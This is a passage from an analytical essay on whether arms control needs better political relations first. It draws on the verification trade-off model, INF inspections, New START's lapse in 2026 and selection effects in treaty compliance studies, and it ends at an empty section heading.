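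Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the war, but said it would continue to respect the treaty's limits on long-range warheads and launchers. Nine months later it withdrew from CFE. Relations with the United States were equally bad both times. The nuclear limits still saved Russia from an expensive arms race, but it had no use for limits on tanks while it was sending every tank it could repair to Ukraine.

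## Is verification a cause or a symptom of better relations?

When Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, he summed up its inspections with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The proverb implies that a treaty needs both, but not how one affects the other, which matters for Gray's argument. If inspections can replace trust, hostile states can limit their weapons before their relations improve. But if governments admit inspectors only once they trust each other, inspections are a sign that relations have already improved.

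During the Cold War, American officials mostly treated verification as a substitute for trust. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that past Soviet violations made verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty.

Soviet officials tended to argue the opposite. Roland Timerbaev, of the foreign ministry, wrote in 1983 that agreements had to rest on "a certain degree of mutual trust". Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that the INF Treaty proved him right. They say inspectors leave a government open to harm, so its leaders will accept them only if they expect the other side not to take advantage. On this view, verification results from better relations.

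Verification could also be a source of better relations. Admitting inspectors may be a credible sign that a government intends to comply, because one that meant to cheat would be reluctant to do it. Wheeler and colleagues accept this too, and think that admitting inspectors requires some trust and then adds to it.

### Why inspectors can be too dangerous to admit

Coe and Vaynman built a formal model in which verification can replace trust completely. It also explains why governments so rarely manage this.

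In the model, state A and state B dispute something they can divide, such as influence over a region. B can build new weapons, and A can only watch for them. (The results are similar when both states can arm and both can watch.) Each round goes as follows.

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of what they dispute.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
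3. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs something and may or may not succeed in that round.
4. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it has not yet succeeded, A has some chance of detecting it, and the chance is higher if B is open to monitoring.

Without an agreement, B arms, and A either tolerates this or fights back. Either outcome wastes resources. Under an agreement, B would not arm, and A would reward B with a larger share of what they dispute. A would withdraw the reward if it caught B cheating.

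For this to work, the chance of detection must be high enough that B does not think cheating is worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The chance must be higher if B could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. The two states need no inspectors when satellites and spies make detection likely enough by themselves, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain the battleship limits of 1922 and SALT I. Satellites and spies may not be enough when a weapon is small or looks like civilian equipment, and then B has to let inspectors in.

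But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how well B guards it and what else it holds. If they learn enough, A will gain more by attacking B, or by building weapons to exploit B's weaknesses, than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal that much. Let *H* be the highest chance of detection that B can safely allow.

This limit depends on what each state could get by breaking the agreement. A could attack, using what its inspectors had learned, and B could expel the inspectors and then arm. The agreement has to leave each state at least as well off as breaking it would. The more the inspectors learn, the more A would gain by attacking, until the two states' minimum demands add up to more than there is to divide.

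So if satellites and spies are not enough, a deal is possible only when *L* ≤ *H*, meaning that the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating is no higher than the highest chance that is still safe. The difficulty of meeting both requirements at once is the transparency–security trade-off.

Invented numbers can illustrate this in a much simplified version of the model. Suppose B gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 15 if A catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, B's expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 10 − 25*p*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 40 per cent. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 12 to A, while breaking it to exploit B's secrets is worth 20*p*, because closer monitoring uncovers more of them. A will then keep the agreement as long as *p* is no higher than 60 per cent. The agreement therefore holds if the chance of detection is between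 40 and 60 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Lowest chance that deters cheating (*L*) | Highest chance that is safe (*H*) | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| B's secrets are worth twice as much to A | 40% | 30% | No |
| The same, but a sensor hides half of the secrets | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Starting case, but B gains 30 by cheating undetected | 67% | 60% | No |

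If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose state B could arm quickly and state A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off under an agreement than without one, because either way it would know at once that B was arming and would respond just as slowly. Until B armed, both states would save money.

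### What the model means for Gray

Gray expected a state with expansionist aims to refuse any limit that mattered. In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B wants more than it has and would arm to get it, but it accepts a limit because it values the reward for restraint more than the chance of arming undetected. They conclude that, with enough monitoring, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests".

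However, A rewards B with a larger share of whatever they are disputing, so the agreement also settles the dispute for as long as it lasts. A critic could call this appeasement with inspections. The model shows that B's aims need not change before an agreement, but not that two states can limit their arms without addressing the dispute. Its agreement is more like the Washington Conference, where governments traded limits on ships for promises about the Pacific, than like SALT.

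Hostility may also make leaked secrets more dangerous. What an inspector learns at an air base is almost harmless if his government would never attack the base, but dangerous if his government is planning to. Greater hostility would then lower *H* and could rule out a deal even if B's aims stayed the same. Coe and Vaynman do not prove this inference from the model, but their account of Iraq supports it.

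After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed the programmes and also protected him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Senior American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam's ambitions also mattered, since he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But palace inspections would have been much less risky for him if the United States had not been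 trying to remove him.

If leaked secrets are the obstacle, governments can try to reduce the leaks by using neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, as Coe and Vaynman suggest. But Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt the inspectors' neutrality.

The model leaves out some of what diplomats worry about. It assumes that both states know how much A would gain from B's secrets. A real government has to guess whether its rival would exploit them, and its guess may depend on how much it trusts that rival. The model also starts with two states that are already bargaining. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must be open to a deal in principle before they can seriously consider how to enforce one. He thinks the United States, Russia and China are not open to one, partly because their leaders do not see failure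 as costly enough. Each also worries that if it seems eager, the others will demand political concessions.

### From refusal to Stockholm

The Soviet Union had refused most inspections since the 1950s. It rejected Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for flights over each other's territory, and in nuclear test ban talks it objected that compulsory visits would amount to espionage. But in 1959 it accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they could see nothing that mattered to Soviet security. Coe and Vaynman infer that Moscow was protecting secrets and did not object to inspection on principle. Trust does not explain the difference well, since Moscow was refusing to admit inspectors from the same countries to its own territory at the time.

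The United States was not always sincere in demanding inspections either. It sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and that the refusal would make the United States look morally better.

The SS-20 made the problem harder because its launchers could move at night and escape the satellites. In response, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any site where the other side might be hiding a missile. Coe and Vaynman date this proposal to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and argue that fears for military secrets held up those talks. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official American history prepared for the Senate, says American negotiators presented their detailed inspection terms on 12 March 1987.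 The National Security Archive also dates the proposal to that month. If the later date is right, the proposal cannot explain the failure in 1983. In any case, Moscow was still rejecting the zero option in 1983, so the two sides were too far apart on numbers for inspections to matter.

The Soviet position first changed in a different negotiation. In January 1984, 35 states began meeting in Stockholm to discuss reducing the risk of war in Europe. Western governments wanted every country to announce large military exercises in advance and let inspectors check. The Soviet General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, warned that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted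 him. According to Wheeler and colleagues, Akhromeyev repeatedly accused the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of "state treason" for supporting inspections.

Akhromeyev then had to present the new policy in Stockholm himself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, he offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, with restricted military areas off limits. NATO asked for five, in aircraft from a neutral country. The conference reached agreement in September. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it the first arms control agreement since SALT II. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* noted that the Soviet Union had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep in its territory.

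*Accord at Stockholm* credited the agreement with reducing the risk of a surprise attack. The Swedish diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin thinks that, because it allowed so few inspections, it mattered more as a breakthrough in principle, which gave governments confidence that the others intended to comply. If he is right, admitting inspectors did more to improve relations than their findings did.

### Moscow says yes and Washington retreats

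Meanwhile, Soviet agencies were deciding that they had exaggerated the dangers of inspection. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to it had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant that military leaders wanted to hide the military's failings from their own government as well as from the Americans. Inspections could even help Gorbachev supervise his generals.

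At Reykjavik in October 1986, Moscow agreed in principle to on-site inspections of medium-range missiles. The following April, Gorbachev offered Shultz more thorough verification than Washington would accept. That month's Soviet draft treaty would have let inspectors visit American bases in other countries and private factories working for the government. Some of this was probably bluff. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their position, and the Soviet draft left out inspections of suspect sites. But in June the Soviets agreed to inspections of the places where they made and stored the missiles.

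By then the American government was having second thoughts about its own proposal. In August 1987 its negotiators stopped asking to search suspect sites at short notice. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared Moscow might accept it. Some American hardliners had supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

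The administration told the public that it no longer needed such strict terms, because the Soviet Union had just agreed to scrap all its medium-range missiles instead of keeping 100 warheads in Asia. A total ban was easier to verify because any missile inspectors found would be a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 warheads they would have had to count the rest. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history confirms that officials also weighed the risk of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive sites and private property. Officials did not relax the terms out of new trust in Moscow. That same week, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of massacring civilians in Afghanistan.

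The negotiators settled verification last, one of the Americans recalls in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016). A missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, caused particular difficulty. In October Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the plant could keep assembling. The United States needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, but Moscow did not want Americans examining the SS-25.

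Their solution was to station thirty American inspectors at the Votkinsk plant, where they could scan every missile canister that left. An X-ray sensor measured the missile's second stage, which differed in size between the two types, and revealed little else. The inspectors could open only eight canisters a year. Soviet inspectors received equivalent rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made parts of the Pershing II. The Soviets watched the sensor closely and later complained that its images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

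Coe and Vaynman argue that new inspection methods like this one persuaded both governments that the trade-off had become mild. The sensor helped them finish the treaty. But Moscow had accepted inspections in principle a year before the two sides settled the arrangements at Votkinsk, so the technology can't explain why it first changed its position.

### Did Gorbachev have to trust Reagan first?

Wheeler and colleagues argue that the Geneva and Reykjavik summits led Gorbachev to trust that Reagan meant no harm, but that he was never sure Reagan could deliver what he promised, because Reagan was losing ground at home. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before.

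American restraint also helped. The Reagan administration conceded little in return for Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not exploit them. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later described three rules it followed: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep arms talks going despite other quarrels, and it would not gloat when Moscow gave way.

The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Gorbachev accepted inspectors at Stockholm before he went to Reykjavik, at a time when he was disappointed that Reagan had rejected his January disarmament plan. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that he might have done so even without the earlier summit in Geneva. In April 1987 he accused the American government of "very real extortion" in a conversation with Shultz, which he described to the Politburo as "good but empty". Two months later he made another large concession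 on inspections.

Wheeler and colleagues identify trust mainly by whether a leader willingly accepts vulnerability. By that test, admitting inspectors shows trust by definition, so it can't also be evidence that trust came first. The recollections of Gorbachev's aides are better evidence because they are independent of the concessions, but memories of these events seem to have become more favorable over time. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called that April meeting with Shultz a "milestone".

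Gorbachev probably did not need to trust Reagan, but he had to believe that the United States would not use what its inspectors learned to attack the Soviet Union, and that his own generals had exaggerated the danger. According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev did not think anyone would attack. He came to these views as part of a wider change of policy in Moscow, before any inspectors arrived. On the Soviet side, then, verification was partly a symptom of political change, though the change was in how Moscow saw the danger and not yet in its relations with Washington.

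In Washington, verification mostly replaced trust. Reagan's officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations from inspectors, and many still doubted its intentions. They signed because they expected to detect cheating that mattered, and they limited the inspections to protect their own secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model describes this side of the negotiation well.

There is less evidence that the inspections improved relations. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made further progress possible. But Reagan was still denouncing Moscow a year after Stockholm. Kydd's reasoning may explain why the effect was limited. If inspectors were more likely to embarrass Soviet generals than to endanger the country, Gorbachev gave up fairly little by admitting them. Admitting them was still good evidence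 that he did not plan to hide large numbers of missiles, since a government planning to do that would have had a strong reason to refuse. But it was much weaker evidence of what he wanted in Afghanistan or Eastern Europe.

Wheeler and colleagues also concede that trust between Reagan and Gorbachev could not have replaced the inspections. Even if the two leaders trusted each other completely on missiles, each needed strict verification to win over colleagues who did not trust the other side.

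## Have hostile states reached agreements without a thaw?

Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy before he signed the INF Treaty, so Gray's critics need cases in which less political change came first. They usually cite smaller agreements, such as hotlines and rules for warships.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states have signed agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad. They agree that hostility makes agreements harder to reach and more valuable, but think analysts have wrongly concluded from this that arms control is possible only when it matters least. Like Fox, they think a government need not trust its rival, provided it believes the rival sees some benefit in the deal. Negotiations also take years, so a government that waits for relations to improve may have nothing ready to sign when they do.

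Their own examples are lopsided, though. They cite SALT I, the 2002 Moscow Treaty on long-range warheads and some measures between India and Pakistan as agreements from good times, but their main example from bad times is the INF Treaty, which a follower of Gray would credit to Gorbachev. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, argues in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence think tank, that agreements became "relatively easy" to reach once the ideological conflict with Moscow had ended.

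Edelman also thinks the Soviet Union had to correct its violations before it could get the treaties of that period. The dates support Egel and Vaynman on this point. Washington signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the radar at Krasnoyarsk was still standing, and Moscow did not resolve the complaint about it until 1989.

### Five agreements and the relations behind them

| Agreement | Relations at the time | Main terms | Later record |
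|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot, April 1817 | Britain and the United States had been at war until early 1815 | Each may keep four small warships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain, with one cannon apiece | Still in force, after some breaches and amendments |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | A direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 |
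| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Ten months after the crisis | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Testing moved underground and continued for decades |
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Détente, with the Vietnam War still going on | American and Soviet warships must not simulate attacks on each other or obstruct each other's formations | The two navies kept meeting to review it in the 1980s |
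| India–Pakistan, December 1988 | A brief warming under new leadership in Pakistan | Neither attacks the other's nuclear facilities, and each gives the other a list of them every year | The exchange of lists continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the mobilisation of 2001–02 |

The two most recent agreements are poor examples of cooperation without a thaw. American and Soviet officials signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit, a day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. The Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's hostile military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, agreed on the nuclear pact orally in December 1985. A year later a huge Indian exercise near the border, called Brasstacks, brought the two armies close to war. The governments signed the pact only in the last days of 1988, when relations were friendlier and Benazir Bhutto had been Pakistan's prime minister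 for a few weeks.

Both agreements have lasted. In January 2002 India and Pakistan exchanged lists of nuclear sites while hundreds of thousands of soldiers faced each other across the border. As Perkovich notes, the two countries have never held official talks on limiting their nuclear weapons, so this narrow pact has lasted for decades without leading to anything larger.

Britain and the United States limited their fleets through the Rush–Bagot agreement in 1817, before they had settled most of their political disputes. During the War of 1812 they had raced to build warships on Lake Ontario, where the British launched a ship in 1814 with more guns than Nelson's *Victory*. They agreed on part of the border between the United States and Canada in 1818, but quarrelled over Maine and Oregon into the 1840s. Both also kept preparing for war on land. Britain finished the Rideau Canal in 1832 so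 that it could move troops and supplies without passing within range of American guns on the St Lawrence.

### Common dangers and relative power

The differences between these agreements matter more for Gray's argument than their number. Some reduced a danger common to both sides, such as a war that neither had chosen. Others limited what one side could do to the other. One difference is what happens if only one side complies. A captain who keeps his guns pointed away from a Soviet destroyer loses very little if its captain does not do the same. But if Britain had dismantled its ships on Lake Ontario and the United States had not, Upper Canada would have been open to invasion.

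In the clearest case of reducing a common danger, the United States acted without a treaty. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These "permissive action links" stopped a thief or rogue officer from arming a weapon without a code. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safety measures in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions, which would also protect Americans by making an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely.

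Even this had possible drawbacks. Some American officers worried that locks would delay a launch in wartime, and an enemy that is confident of its control over its weapons may feel freer to keep them ready to fire. Hostility also limited how much the United States would share. American officials passed on the idea and some general principles but not detailed designs, and it is unclear how much Soviet engineers learned from them. The United States shared this much without a rapprochement, but the rapprochement that followed the Soviet collapse allowed it to go much further and help Russia store and transport its warheads securely.

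The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement also dealt mainly with shared dangers, and neither removed any weapons. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive in 1962, and American and Soviet ships had collided while harassing each other at sea.

The India–Pakistan pact is closer to a ban on attacks that neither side much wanted to make. Pakistan had feared an attack on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, particularly after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But India had reactors within reach of Pakistani aircraft, and an attack could have spread radioactive material across the region. The pact offered some reassurance that neither side would attack.

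The Partial Test Ban Treaty is harder to classify. Fallout was a common danger, and by the early 1960s parents in both countries had reason to worry about radioactive strontium in milk. But the treaty also restricted weapons development. In 1961 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, far too large to test underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the ban would preserve a Soviet lead in such weapons. The treaty therefore had some depth, but not much, because both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

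Rush–Bagot is therefore the only one of the five agreements that plainly cut a capability both sides had recently valued. But both governments had started laying up ships to save money before they exchanged notes, so the agreement did more to prevent another arms race than to end the first one.

### Would Gray have minded?

Gray could have accepted nearly all of these cases. He thought hostile states would refuse meaningful limits, and he could say that a telephone line or a rule about pointing guns deprives neither government of anything it wants to use against the other. He had already accepted in 1983 that arms control could help modestly, and these agreements are good examples of such help.

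This reply preserves the paradox but narrows it considerably. If measures that require little sacrifice don't count, the paradox becomes the claim that rivals will not give up much power relative to each other. That is more plausible but less interesting than the claim that arms control is available only when it is little needed. By Schelling and Halperin's definition, an agreement that makes war less likely is a success even if the parties give up almost nothing, and enemies need a hotline most when they are hostile.

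Gray's defenders have a stronger case when they say that agreements requiring small concessions are weak evidence about agreements requiring large ones. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, does not show that Washington and Beijing could cap their missiles. Only one of the older agreements is a decent example of hostile states limiting their relative power. It covered small fleets on lakes, and the governments involved had just fought an expensive war and were keen to save money. The ABM Treaty is better evidence for critics who want to refute Gray on his own terms.

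### Can a crisis replace rapprochement?

The hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year, which suggests that fear can partly substitute for better relations. Weisiger thinks it took that crisis to make the danger of nuclear war clear, and that nothing comparable has happened since.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hotline would halve the yearly chance of an accidental war, that such a war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, and that running the line takes money and effort worth 1 unit a year from each. If leaders think the yearly chance of war is one in 1,000, the hotline is worth only 0.5 units a year to each side, so they won't build it. After a bad scare, they may put the chance at one in 100. The hotline is then worth 5 units a year, so they build it, although they dislike each other as much as before. A treaty that also required each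 side to give up a military advantage worth 50 units a year would still fail. On this account, a crisis should lead to agreements on preventing accidents but not to limits on the main arsenals, which is roughly what happened in 1963.

The crisis was not the only cause. Test ban talks had already begun in 1958. The Soviet quarrel with China was also worsening, and in July 1963 Soviet officials received a hostile Chinese delegation in Moscow during the same weeks that they finished the treaty with the Americans and the British. The quarrel gave Moscow a new reason to want calmer relations with the West and to discourage China from building a bomb.

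The Cuban missile crisis produced a modest détente but not a rapprochement. In June 1963 Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and that autumn he approved a sale of wheat to it. But the two countries settled none of their main disputes. Fear made both governments more careful about accidents, but it also gave the Soviet Union a motive to arm. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, is said to have warned an American official after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. Over the next decade the Soviet Union built well over a thousand long-range missiles.

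Weisiger doubts that other scares, such as false alarms or the Able Archer exercise of 1983, much affected how open governments were to arms control. He thinks Moscow might learn from a nuclear crisis over Ukraine that threats work and that American uncertainty about Russian weapons is useful. The longer the world goes without a nuclear war, he argues, the harder it becomes to generate the concern that motivated negotiators in the 1960s.

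### How New START outlasted the thaw

New START is a better test of Gray's view than any hotline, because it limited the weapons that matter most to both parties. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Good Authority's *Good to Know* describes the treaty as part of the "Russian reset", Obama's attempt to make the relationship more cooperative, and notes that each side could make 18 inspections a year. The signing fits Gray's view fairly well because it happened during the reset, although the treaty was so large a part of the reset that it is hard to say which came first.

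Relations between the United States and Russia collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but both countries kept inspecting each other's bases and cutting their forces under New START. They met the treaty's limits on time in February 2018. The treaty would have ended in February 2021, but two weeks after Joe Biden took office, he and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it for five years.

The inspections ended before the limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, it stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States then stopped sending its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning were that Washington stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join future talks. The Union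 of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* calls this an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine.

Yet the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. Its 2024 report said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. So Russia roughly kept to the limits for three years without inspectors, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia's invasion. The order of events fits the argument that hostility makes it more dangerous to admit inspectors.

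Others are more sceptical of New START. Schneider (2026) writes in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that Russia had been violating the treaty for years. Edelman points out that the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, whatever its actual load, so the real warhead totals could be well above 1,550. Russia may have kept to the limits because it did not want many more weapons.

The spare capacity on both sides gives some idea of how much the treaty constrained them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. With bombers included, both deployed arsenals could nearly double. This capacity doesn't show that either government wanted to expand, but each had planned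 its new weapons assuming the other would stay within the limits.

### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The failure to replace it is better evidence on this question than the expiry itself, because the treaty's text allowed only one extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that the deadline passed without an American response. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

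For a time it looked as if Russia and the United States might informally limit their forces. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) records that on 11 February Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov promised to keep Russian forces steady for now if the United States did the same. Press reports suggested that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an understanding, but senior State Department official Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement. In September, after Trump had proposed talks with both Russia and China, the Kremlin's spokesman called arms control talks with Washington "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

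On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). Daryl Kimball pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without any tangible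 result on arms control.

Trump said the Shenzhen summit had built "fantastic relationships", and American allies worry that he is too close to the other two leaders. If cordial relations between leaders were enough for arms control, it should be easier now than in 2018, when Russia and the United States completed their cuts under New START. Gray would answer that there has been no rapprochement because the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan remain. That is a fair answer, but both conflicts already existed in 2018.

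Moscow and Beijing have taken a position similar to Gray's, that political relations must improve before arms control can proceed. Two days before New START expired, Ryabkov said that even a dialogue on strategic stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. China last held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. These statements are weak evidence that politics must come first because, as Weisiger argues, a government may weaken its bargaining position by seeming eager to negotiate.

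China may be bargaining over numbers too. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes Trump saying the Chinese had offered to stop building if he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. It also notes that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins talks. An omission and Trump's account of a private conversation are both weak evidence.

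Because inspections are not possible for now, the Federation of American Scientists suggests an agreement that countries could monitor by using satellites to count missile launchers and heavy bombers. This would resemble SALT I and would need little goodwill. It would also share SALT's main weakness of not counting warheads. Adding warheads to existing missiles is the quickest way for either country to expand its missile forces.

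## What do studies of many agreements show?

Single cases can't show how much hostility lowers the chances of an agreement, or whether relations usually improve afterwards, so political scientists compare dozens or hundreds of agreements. Their main difficulty is that states choose which agreements to sign. If relations between the signatories were already improving, they will look better after a treaty even if the treaty does nothing.

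### Why good compliance proves little

In the early 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars pointed out that states usually keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violators, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with an analogy about school orchestras. A school board member goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has kept its music budget. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

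States can choose treaties that are easy to keep, so Downs and colleagues argue that a record of compliance means little until we know a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They count both SALT agreements as shallow. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

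They accept that INF, CFE and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, look much deeper. But they doubt that Soviet plans from before these treaties are a fair baseline, because the political system that made the plans was disappearing. They write that nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. This objection applies more to CFE and START I than to INF, which Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. He first tried to trade his medium-range missiles for limits on American missile defences, so he probably would not have scrapped them for nothing.

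Downs and colleagues also used a model of trade to show why deep agreements are harder to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, agree to reduce them, and can punish cheating by raising them again. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. If arms control works similarly, good compliance with high ceilings is weak evidence of whether rivals would obey low ones.

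The clearest measurement of the selection effect comes from a monetary agreement rather than an arms control agreement. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and the others did so in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before signing. Among governments that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years beforehand. After adjusting for the reasons governments sign, including some that can't be measured directly, Von Stein found that the promise itself had little effect.

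Beth Simmons had found a large effect in an earlier study of the same data. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), she and Daniel Hopkins disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them. The second point is surely right. If the states that joined were already more willing to comply, comparing them with states that stayed out is worthless as a measure of the treaty's effect, but the treaty may still have changed their behavior.

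The selection effect is probably smaller in arms control than the IMF case suggests. IMF officials generally urged governments to sign only after they had lifted their restrictions, and nobody vets two rivals this way before they negotiate. But if Gray is right, a similar selection still occurs, because the most hostile rivals never reach an agreement.

### How selection can hide a benefit

An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, 40 fairly calm and 60 hostile. Over the next five years, 10 per cent of the calm pairs and 50 per cent of the hostile ones will have a serious military dispute, whether or not they sign a treaty. If 30 calm pairs and 6 hostile ones sign treaties, 17 per cent of the pairs with a treaty will have a dispute, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. The treaties will seem to have prevented disputes, but the gap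 exists only because calm pairs were more likely to sign.

Selection can also make a useful treaty look useless. Von Stein compares this to a drug whose users are in worse health than other people because it is the sick who take it. Suppose a treaty halves the risk of a dispute, but only frightened governments want to sign, so 40 of the hostile pairs sign and none of the calm ones do. Then 25 per cent of the pairs with a treaty have a dispute, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

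Gray's paradox implies the first kind of selection, in which pairs of states that are already calm sign agreements. The 1963 hotline is an example of the second, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Both kinds probably occur, so we can't assume that a simple comparison overstates the effect of arms control.

### Before and after the signing

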